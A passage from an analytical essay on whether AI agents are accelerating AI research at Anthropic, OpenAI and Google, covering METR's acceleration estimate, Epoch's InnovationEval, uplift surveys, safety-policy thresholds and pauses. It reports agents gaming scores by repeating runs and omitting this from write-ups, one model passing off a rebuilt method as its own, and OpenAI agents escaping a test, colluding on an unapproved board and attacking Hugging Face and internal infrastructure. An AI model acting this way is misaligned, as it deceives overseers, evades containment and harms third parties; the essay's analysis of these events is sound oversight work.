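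Anthropic reports that the agents designed every experiment and that people contributed little except the direction. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, which is a large part of the work when the question is as vague as "how do we supervise something smarter than us?" Once success is measured by a score from 0 to 100, the problem looks much more like the ones AlphaEvolve solves. The agents still had to come up with research ideas, which goes beyond making a program faster, but the score always showed whether an idea had worked.

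The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This is the most important caveat because the purpose of the research is to find a method that works when nobody can check it. Anthropic could calculate the 97% only because it had the correct answers. People supervising an AI that knows more than they do won't have those answers, so they will have to trust a method because it worked on easier cases. If the agents' method stops working well on a larger model, supervisors can't yet trust it on that basis.

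One possible reason for the poor transfer is that the agents had hundreds of hours to find whatever worked on this particular test. Human researchers also overfit, but they usually try fewer things. The experiment is strong evidence that agents can search a well-defined research problem thoroughly and cheaply, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic can hand alignment research over to them, because a person still has to find the right problem and notice when a high score is misleading.

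### Copying a result and discovering one

OpenAI has published tests of research ability that anyone can use. MLE-bench, from 2024, tests agents on 75 machine learning competitions originally held for people. PaperBench, from 2025, tests whether they can reproduce 20 recent AI papers from scratch, including writing the code. The best agent in OpenAI's original PaperBench tests scored 21% and used a model from Anthropic, a competitor.

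AI has since become much better at reproducing research. Anthropic reports that AI scores on CORE-Bench, an easier test that supplies the paper's code and data, rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later. But reproducing a paper starts from an idea that is known to work, while researchers normally don't know whether an idea will work and spend much of their time on ones that fail.

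In the autumn, Epoch AI tested the harder ability by having agents try to invent a new post-training technique (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a human-written paper that the models had never seen. The paper was on SDPO, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

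OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best attempt. On a generous reading, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gains, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared the methods at similar training times and left out gains from repeated runs, only 15% remained. Even that 15% seems to have come from older methods the model already had access to. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

Both models also reported better results than their methods justified. When their ideas didn't work, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Scores vary by chance, so this can make a useless method look effective. If its scores typically vary by about one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. Fable 5 described its repeat runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", yet it mentioned them only in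 passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

The misleading write-ups may matter more for automation than the low scores. A developer can run a thousand agents and ignore the 990 that find nothing, as long as it can tell which ten succeeded. If all thousand report success, people have to check every result, and research has the same review bottleneck that Anthropic describes for code. Owen and Bye had to review the submissions this way. An automatic scorer solves the problem only if the agent can't improve its score by luck.

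Epoch's 15% and Anthropic's 97% can both be right, because they come from different comparisons. Anthropic's was easy for an AI to win, since its agents competed with two people who had a week. Epoch's was hard, since its agents competed with a finished paper that Epoch had chosen because its method worked, and nobody knows how many human teams tried to improve post-training that year and found nothing. The models don't explain the gap, since Epoch tested newer ones. A fairer test would give human researchers who hadn't read the SDPO paper the same 3,000 GPU-hours.

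The agents had trouble carrying out a research idea as well as coming up with one, which is surprising given how well AI does on reproduction tests. Even models that knew the answer fell short. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique and gave up after several bad experiments. Fable 5 didn't match the original result even when it was given the paper's text. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is "far from automating AI R&D", but they say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

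This test covers only one task, and a different paper could give a different result. It is still useful, because the organisation that ran it doesn't sell the models and because it is one of the few direct comparisons between the developers on open-ended research. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models failed in much the same way.

### Strategy or openness?

Each company's publications match how it describes itself. OpenAI, which has set dates, publishes benchmarks and usage data for tracking progress. Anthropic, which warns about loss of control, published an experiment on alignment. Google announced savings in its data centres, and researchers at Meta wrote a paper arguing for keeping people involved. Someone who read only these documents would conclude that the four companies were pursuing quite different kinds of automation.

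That conclusion would be too strong, because companies publish what they can share without losing a competitive advantage. Anthropic loses little if a rival copies its alignment experiment, and it may even benefit. Google can announce a better scheduling rule because few companies have enough machines to profit from it. But publishing a recipe that lets agents improve pre-training would give rivals an advantage, and Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment show that it does hold back what might help them. Anthropic could be running ten times as many agents on capabilities as on alignment without its published research looking any different.

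The gap between public and private research will probably widen. In Exploring ChatGPT's *AI Isn't Just Improving*, 17 of the 25 AI researchers interviewed expected companies to increasingly keep advanced AI R&D systems for internal use. In October, Perrigo's *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (2026) already called an inside account of the companies' pursuit of self-improving AI "a rare look".

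The methods developers do disclose are similar. People choose the problem, agents try many variations, and a scorer picks the best. Researchers who move between companies take their experience with them, even if they can't take the code, which makes it hard for any developer to keep a distinctive approach for long.

Spending doesn't distinguish the companies either. Google DeepMind's strategy chief, Jasjeet Sekhon, described the industry's trillion-dollar investment in AI infrastructure as a bet on recursive self-improvement (RSI), according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*. He acknowledged that today's revenue can't justify it. If he is right, the companies are all making the same bet with most of their money. But a data centre can also serve customers or train an ordinary model, so a company would want many of the same chips even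 if it thought full RSI was impossible.

Overall, hiring and publications show differences in openness and organisation more clearly than differences in strategy. The best evidence of a different strategy is that OpenAI has appointed a leader specifically for recursive self-improvement, while Google supports an outside company that is trying to automate research. Even this comparison depends on what other companies have announced, since Anthropic could have a team as large as OpenAI's without having disclosed who runs it.

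## How much faster is research going, and can the developers be compared?

The share of code that agents write, the hours they run and the tasks they finish describe work inside a company, but they don't measure how fast its AI improves. METR tried to measure that at Anthropic, and on 5 November 2026 it reported that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to.

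### What METR had to work with

METR's study ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

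Anthropic could turn down individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR worked only from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models, so the scores for those models are Anthropic's own. Having those scores is still a big improvement on public data. METR could place a model that Anthropic never released on the timeline at the date most employees got access to it, whereas other outsiders see only launches.

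### Two slopes on one graph

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives the recent trend as about 29 points a year. That would make the earlier trend about 15 points a year.

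The interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is. It covers the uncertainty in each model's score, but not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include or how far apart in difficulty to place the tasks. Any such index has to assume how large these gaps in difficulty are. The larger the gaps between the hardest tasks, the more a model counts as having improved when it solves a few more of them. Different assumptions about the gaps move the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR found most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

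The estimated speedup also depends on the date chosen for the break. When Anthropic fitted this kind of trend in April, it estimated that growth was 1.86 times as fast after a break at Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast after a break at Opus 4.6, which was released about two months before the newest model in the data. METR had six more months of models, which makes such extreme results less likely.

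Much of the extra information comes from models the public has never used. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier Anthropic estimate was about 1.7, and that the recent internal models raise it to 1.9. The internal models also make it hard to believe that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos Preview in April and then went back to its old pace, which one could argue from the public models alone. But dprkay's refits of the graph suggest a compromise that also matches the data quite well, in which a jump at Mythos is followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, which would still be a large acceleration.

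When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would make the later improvement look too large. Another possibility it gives is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores less trustworthy than Anthropic's.

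The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR's study with a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread begun that year. OpenAI's scores on the public index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Anthropic's scores did the same only in late 2025, so each company has sped up once, by a similar factor. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's speed-up could come from the same change in training methods, made a year later.

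This is a good objection. Epoch AI had already found accelerations on three of four measures of AI capability and linked them to reasoning models. The objection would also help explain the 1.4, since a baseline that includes OpenAI's models already includes OpenAI's speed-up. METR partly agrees, because it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. The two sides disagree about what has kept the pace high since then, and the graph doesn't show which is right. OpenAI's scores also kept rising at the faster rate after 2024, without much help from agents.

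The index may also miss some of what matters most for automated research. Model 2, which Anthropic kept for internal use, scored only 1.5 points higher on it than Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. Yet Mowshowitz reports a big jump on a test of how well the model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers.

### METR's judgment and its guess about the cause

METR's main conclusion is a judgment based on more than the index. Most of the team thought that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Some members disagreed. METR also warned that progress on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define and grade, may not have sped up as much (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid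 slowdown calls*).

METR confidently ruled out one explanation for the acceleration, that Anthropic had begun to increase its training compute faster. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) points out that METR had no decisive evidence on the other explanations. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast as before. If the pace is really only 1.3 times what it was, the same share gives 1.24 times.

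Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that some ideas used to go untested because coding each one could take two days, and that with AI the staff now try far more of them. AI could plausibly speed up research this way, but neither researcher could easily know what the company would have achieved without it.

The cause of the speedup matters because a burst of hiring raises the pace once, while a gain from AI could grow with each new model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

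### The missing evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and some of the redactions directly concern what is causing the current pace of research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that METR's reasons for believing AI accounts for most of that pace are not public. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the study or see the unredacted version. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

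Outsiders can therefore dispute the index, and some have, but they must take METR's word on the two questions that matter most for a forecast. METR acknowledged that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, agreed that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said they protect commercial secrets that rivals could use.

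METR negotiated some protection against misleading redactions. It could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it. Publishing everything might not settle the argument. METR says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

### Two reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

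METR has also reviewed what Anthropic writes about automated research in its risk reports. The February report concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with this conclusion but not with the argument for it, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field.

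Besides criticizing the staff survey's design, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the survey was too small, which makes a single answer matter more. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that much of the argument rested on material the public could not see, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold this material.

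METR could compare public and private versions of the August report. Anthropic publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold, and its private central estimate, according to Brinsa, was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

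The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than two. But the measurement errors are far larger than the 0.03 difference, and a reader would probably have imagined something like 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Chan and Huamani quote METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", which nobody could have discovered from the public version alone.

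METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, although METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both reviews accepted a reassuring conclusion but found fault with what Anthropic told the public to support it.

### How can research double its pace if agents can't do research?

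A month before METR's study came out, Epoch AI published InnovationEval, the test in which agents tried to invent a post-training technique and achieved at most 15% of the gain from a human-made one. It may seem odd that AI could do so poorly on this test and still be doubling a company's pace.

The results are about different things. METR studied a company in which people choose the ideas and use AI for much of the other work, while InnovationEval required an agent to do everything from the idea to the analysis without help. Suppose one idea in twenty works, and each takes a researcher one day to think of and assess and two days to implement. A success then takes 60 days on average. If an agent cuts implementation to half a day, a success takes 30 days. The agent has doubled the pace of research without contributing any ideas, and it could still score zero on InnovationEval.

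The example assumes the company has the chips to run its experiments twice as often. It also assumes that the agents implement ideas well, and on this point the two findings are harder to reconcile. Owen and Bye conclude that executing ideas remains a bottleneck, because even models that knew the human-made method failed to match its results. But those agents worked alone, whereas a researcher at Anthropic can notice after an hour that an agent has misunderstood the idea and correct it. Anthropic's staff also had newer internal models, and most of their experiments are probably easier than reproducing a successful paper.

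METR's findings about autonomy are close to Epoch's. It wrote that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR's study is therefore the better evidence about the present pace, and InnovationEval about how far away full RSI is. A company could double or triple its research speed before its agents did well on InnovationEval.

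The misleading write-ups that Epoch found would limit this kind of speed-up too, because researchers would have to spend time checking results instead of pursuing the next idea. In the transcripts, both models recognised that their repeated runs would inflate their scores, although Owen and Bye can't say how much of this was intentional cheating and how much was confusion.

### Why staff estimates of uplift vary so much

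In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work. The average for October was about 12 times faster. METR gave the answers little weight.

A person can understand "12 times faster" in several ways. Redwood Research separates four ideas that people call uplift:

- how much faster everyone would have to work, without AI, to be as productive as they are with it (serial labour acceleration)
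- how many times larger the staff would have to be (parallel labour acceleration)
- how much longer last week's tasks would have taken without AI
- what share of the work AI does

The same workplace could give very different answers to these questions. Ten times as many people would get much less done than the same people working ten times faster, because a larger group has to coordinate and many tasks must happen in order. Answers to the third question are also large, because last week's tasks include some that nobody would have done without AI.

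This distinction makes it hard to compare OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI asked staff how many colleagues they would give up for access to agents, which is close to measuring parallel labour acceleration. In its March poll, Anthropic asked how much people produced. Because the questions differ, the gap between OpenAI's implied 1.7 and Anthropic's median of 4 doesn't show that Claude helps more than Codex.

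Redwood guessed that the serial acceleration at Anthropic was really about 1.55 when staff were reporting four. It converts such figures into a pace of AI progress by assuming that a third of progress comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect, and two thirds from better algorithms, which need both labour and compute for experiments. If staff work *L* times as fast, then

$$\text{acceleration factor} = \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3}L^{0.55}$$

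An *L* of 1.55 makes research about 1.2 times as fast. To double the pace, staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast. The exponent is a guess, and Redwood considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With 0.7, staff would have to work 3.7 times as fast, and with 0.3, 21 times.

Cotra starts from METR's doubling. If overall progress is twice as fast but training compute has not grown faster, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the labour speedup has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates a speedup of about ten times and notes that this is close to the 12 in the Slack polls.

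I would not read much into the match, because Cotra calls the ten very uncertain and an emoji vote can't confirm it. But the calculation does count against Anthropic's estimate in the spring that doubling the pace would take an uplift about ten times what it observed, or about 40. If METR is right about the pace and its cause, Anthropic had doubled its pace by October with an uplift that its own staff put at only 12. Redwood had argued in the spring that about five would be enough.

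Self-reports may also be wrong because people misjudge their own speed. METR surveyed technical workers in May and found a median reported gain of 3 times in speed but 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. Respondents thought the gain in value had been 1.3 times in March 2025 and expected it to be 2.5 times by March 2027. Few contradicted themselves, which is stronger evidence against careless answers than against a mistake they all share.

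METR has tried to avoid the problem with randomised trials. In 2025 it assigned experienced open-source programmers to do some of their tasks with AI and others without it. Willison reported that they took 19% longer with AI. The result was unexpected, and it is still a good reason to doubt people's impressions. But it is out of date as evidence about speed, because it covers only tools from early 2025.

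The trials have also become harder to run. In a follow-up, METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of the developers withheld some tasks from the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. Those are presumably the tasks where AI helps most, so METR thinks it underestimated the speedup. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, and trials will cover only the tasks they are still willing to do by hand.

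Records of people's work have the opposite bias. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts from its own staff, dividing the estimated time a task would take without AI by the time a person spent on it with AI. It counted a ten-minute period only if the person typed something during it, so an agent that ran alone for an hour after one instruction added only ten minutes to the person's time. The method also counts tasks that nobody would have done without AI as full time savings, and METR's *Notes* therefore describe the analysis as a way to find an upper bound.

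People have disagreed about counts of code in the same way. Kwa argues for a large uplift at Anthropic partly on the grounds that other work can't be a strict bottleneck. If half of a researcher's time went to other work that had to grow in proportion to the code, even instant coding could only double the amount of code, and Anthropic reported eight times as much. But the argument holds only if the extra code is worth having. One reader replied that their own company can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

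### The companies' figures side by side

The table gives the headline figures from the three companies that publish the most, with METR's estimate for comparison. Meta's July investor call and Musk's reported remarks about xAI contain nothing that would fit there.

| Developer | Headline figure | What it measures | Who measured it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.9 times the earlier pace | Yearly rise in benchmark scores after October 2025, compared with before | METR, from Anthropic's data | Open-ended work and the cause of the rise |
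| Anthropic | 8 times as much code | Code merged per engineer, compared with earlier years | Anthropic | Whether the extra code was worth writing |
| OpenAI | 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day | Running time of agents | OpenAI | Whether the agents produced anything useful |
| Google DeepMind | More than 75% of production code | Share of code produced by AI | Google | How much correction the code needed, and all work other than coding |

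Each of these figures measures something different. The 1.9 is a ratio between slopes of a benchmark index, and the 8 is a ratio between amounts of code. OpenAI's figure is hours of running time per hour of human work, and Google's is a percentage of code. They can't be converted to a common unit, so it makes no sense to ask whether 5.7 agent-workdays is more automation than 75% of the code.

Anthropic and Google can be roughly compared on one measure that isn't in the table, the share of code that AI writes. Their figures are similar, but Google found no significant acceleration of its research as a whole, while METR thinks Anthropic's pace has about doubled.

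InnovationEval puts two companies' models on the same scale, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than Fable 5. But it compares public models working alone, so a company with a slightly worse public model could still do research faster if it had more chips, stronger internal models or researchers who used their agents better.

### What a common measure would need

The acceleration factor is the natural measure for comparing developers, but the result depends on the baseline period chosen for all of them, because OpenAI sped up in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. OpenAI might seem hardly to have accelerated since early 2025, while Anthropic would seem to have doubled its pace, but both might have doubled theirs since 2023. A fair comparison would probably have to report each company's full history of scores rather than one ratio.

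Every company would also have to include its internal models, dated by when its staff could first use them. Otherwise a company that releases models quickly would look faster than one that keeps its best models internal.

Another difficulty is that scores on automatic tests overstate how much useful work agents do. METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the code changes from recent agents that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests. Open-ended tests like InnovationEval are closer to real research, but they are expensive and need people to check the results. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as models improve.

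None of this would separate AI's contribution from that of new staff, more chips or better training methods. A developer could learn a lot about AI's contribution by giving a new internal model to a randomly chosen half of its teams a few weeks before the rest. Asking people to work without AI spoiled METR's follow-up trial. This design avoids that, but it would measure only the benefit of the newest model over the previous one. Estimates of the total benefit would still depend largely on surveys, which would at least have to use one of Redwood's four definitions and the same wording at every developer.

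Finally, an outsider would need similar access to each company, under the same redaction rules. Anthropic has allowed one such study. Sam Altman said in September that he supported giving independent evaluators employee-like access, so OpenAI would be the obvious place for the next study.

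## What would make each developer slow down or stop?

METR estimates that Anthropic has doubled its pace, and Anthropic's safety policy sets a doubling as an AI R&D threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have AI R&D thresholds, but the three companies set them at different levels and attached different consequences. The same acceleration could therefore require one company to act but not another.

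### Three thresholds

Anthropic's wording comes from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026. The OpenAI wording below comes from the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, and the Google wording from the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Threshold | What crosses it | What must follow | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
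| Anthropic, automated R&D | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Stronger security, logging, alignment tests and outside review; a delay only in some competitive situations | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and an outside trust |
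| OpenAI, "High" | AI help worth as much as a very good mid-career research engineer for every researcher, compared with 2024 | Stronger security | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group; a board committee oversees |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The same people |
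| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Stronger security, and a review of the safety case before release or large-scale internal use | Google's internal governance bodies |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same review, with a higher level of security | The same bodies |

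If AI doubled the pace of progress at all three companies, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold. Google probably would have too, although it puts no number on "substantially" and would have to decide for itself. OpenAI would still be far from "Critical", which requires progress at five times the pace. OpenAI therefore has the strictest consequence but by far the latest trigger.

OpenAI's definition requires the faster pace to last "several months", which delays the trigger further. If that means three months at five times the 2024 pace, OpenAI would make fifteen months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before the condition was met. It could act sooner if it noticed that it had a superhuman research scientist, but both outsiders and companies find research judgment the hardest ability to test.

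OpenAI's lower threshold looks much closer. In November, OpenAI surveyed staff on how many colleagues they would give up for frontier agents. The answers implied an uplift of about 1.7, or two thirds of an extra colleague per person, which is a little short of the threshold of one good engineer each. The uplift over 2024 might be higher, since a team that lost its frontier agents would presumably keep some older tools. But crossing this threshold only obliges OpenAI to improve its security.

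Each company has also left itself room to respond to competitors. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that it announces the change and judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully. Google presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that they protect society only if everyone adopts them. (Microsoft's draft code governs how a model should behave rather than when the company should stop building new ones.)

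### What Anthropic has promised

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It then rewrote the policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and said of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It reasoned that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

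Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. Anthropic makes a reasonable argument about what one developer would achieve by pausing alone. But the company gave up an unconditional promise in order to prepare for a situation that it acknowledged had not yet arisen.

Anthropic's new policy commits it to holding back a model past the automated R&D threshold in two cases. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good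 as theirs.

Neither commitment applies in a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards. Anthropic would then have to improve its security and publish its assessment, but it would not have to wait. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, which leaves the decision open. The "clear evidence" condition is also hard to meet when the companies keep their best models internal. Anthropic would need to know about unreleased models at OpenAI and Google, and those companies have as much reason as Anthropic to keep such models secret.

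Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether development continues. They need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, if a major part of their case is that other companies' models pose the same risks anyway. This check is useful because it covers the argument that a company in a race would find most tempting. However, the chief executive and the officer would normally judge whether their own case depends on that argument.

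### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

In August, Anthropic reported that it had not yet reached a doubling but was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE. By early November, it was stating in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who quotes the prospectus, compared METR's results with the policy's wording and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

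METR was more cautious and was judging an earlier date. It found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July were already past the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Cotra was writing about the pace in October. Both could be right, and so could Anthropic's August statement, if the company passed the threshold sometime between July and October. The prospectus is the closest Anthropic has come to an answer, and the position it takes differs very little from Cotra's.

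The definition requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would have expected, and also at twice the fastest rate it sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much. "Twice the rate" means two normal years of progress in one. If compute and algorithms each improved threefold in a normal year, the combined gain would be ninefold, and a doubled rate would mean a gain of 81-fold, not 18-fold. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

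METR's results fit most of this. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, which easily meets a test that requires only plausibility, and it found no obvious bottleneck ahead. The measured rate is weaker evidence. METR's main estimate was 1.9, with a wide margin of error, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, so someone could still deny that Anthropic had reached 2.

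But the definition also covers a doubling that Anthropic *expects*. A company that thinks it will probably reach a doubled pace next quarter has already met that part of the definition. "May imminently meet" expresses a possibility rather than an expectation, and lawyers write prospectuses cautiously, but the difference is small. Cotra's reading is probably the better one, and at the least, Anthropic would have trouble explaining what further evidence it is waiting for.

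Very little would change if Anthropic agreed that it had crossed the threshold. It would have to provide the public with an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report, which METR has in effect already done for the August section on automated research. It would also have to finish its planned security projects and keep searchable logs of all critical AI development work. Its two commitments to delay would take effect, but they probably wouldn't require a delay, because competitors are close behind and Anthropic can't be sure of their safeguards. So the dispute over the threshold is more about how alarmed people should be than about whether Anthropic must stop.

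Anthropic has also changed the threshold repeatedly. It added one in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and revised the definition in April and again in July. In the July revision, it settled a question from internal discussion about whether AI crosses the threshold by only offsetting a slowdown. If good ideas became harder to find and progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, then AI that kept it at the old pace would be doubling the speed of research. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because nothing in this case suggests that progress is about to speed up.

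That is sensible if the purpose is to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, but it also means that a company could depend on AI for half its progress without crossing this part of the threshold. In a review of the August report, Mowshowitz noted that the definitions had gone from simple statements to much more specific ones. More detail makes a definition easier to apply, but a company that revises its threshold while approaching it will always be suspected of moving the threshold to avoid crossing it. Anthropic explains the change by saying that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and the argument over 1.9 and 2 supports that.

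### The pause at OpenAI

An accident, not a threshold for research ability, caused the only pause in frontier training that a company has described in detail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored.

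On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training containers, the sealed-off software environments in which agents work. It brought the service back with many more restrictions. For two weeks it also stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

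OpenAI did not stop all research. It resumed some work under stronger controls and kept other work paused. Astra-class models, which OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra, kept using some compute between 20 July and 6 August. More than half of that compute went to runs meant to test the new safety and security measures.

OpenAI did pause, but the pause was short and disrupted its work little. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra about a month after the pause ended. OpenAI decided when to stop and when to resume, and although it raised its safety standards in between, no outsider had to agree that they were high enough. The company was also not fully open about incidents of this kind. According to Kahn, evidence emerged in early September that a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed it.

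The events that followed are more informative about pauses in general. On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have "critical" abilities in cyberattack, the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. As with automated research, the 2025 wording calls for a halt at this level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI moved all work on Astra into more secure research environments. Over the following week, compute for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while compute for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

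OpenAI gives only percentages, but they are enough to work out the effect on the total. If Astra's allocation was 100 units before the restriction, it lost 59 and the other models gained about 50. That gain was a 17.2% increase, so the other models must already have had around 290 units. The total therefore fell from roughly 390 units to 381, or little more than 2%.

OpenAI imposed the restriction to keep a model with dangerous hacking skills in a secure place, and the restriction greatly reduced the amount of less secure work on that model. But it did almost nothing to slow AI research. Researchers found other uses for their idle chips, and some of what they learned by training other models presumably carried over to Astra later.

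The figures cover only one week and only the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed. The other models' share might have grown somewhat anyway. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with substitution, although researchers' accounts also suggested this. The replacement work was probably less valuable to OpenAI than the work on Astra, or its researchers would have been doing it already. So pausing work on one model does set the developer back, but much less than the fall in that model's compute suggests.

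By contrast, the July shutdown of the container service sharply reduced total reinforcement learning compute, because every team that trained in those containers had to rebuild its workflow. When a restriction affects something all projects share, researchers have fewer projects to move their chips to. To slow research deliberately, a developer would have to limit its total compute for experiments or restrict what all its agents may do, rather than restrict one named model.

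Anthropic's 14-day limit on using a new model for research has a similar gap, but Anthropic can substitute an older agent rather than a different training run, so OpenAI's 85% doesn't apply directly. For two weeks, Anthropic loses roughly what the new model adds as a research assistant over the previous one.

OpenAI concludes from its own data that people who discuss the pace of AI should also discuss where restricted compute should go. For example, a rule could reserve the freed chips for monitoring and security, as OpenAI did with most of Astra's compute during the pause. That would help only if someone could tell safety work from capability work, and the two overlap a great deal.

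### Calls for everyone to slow down

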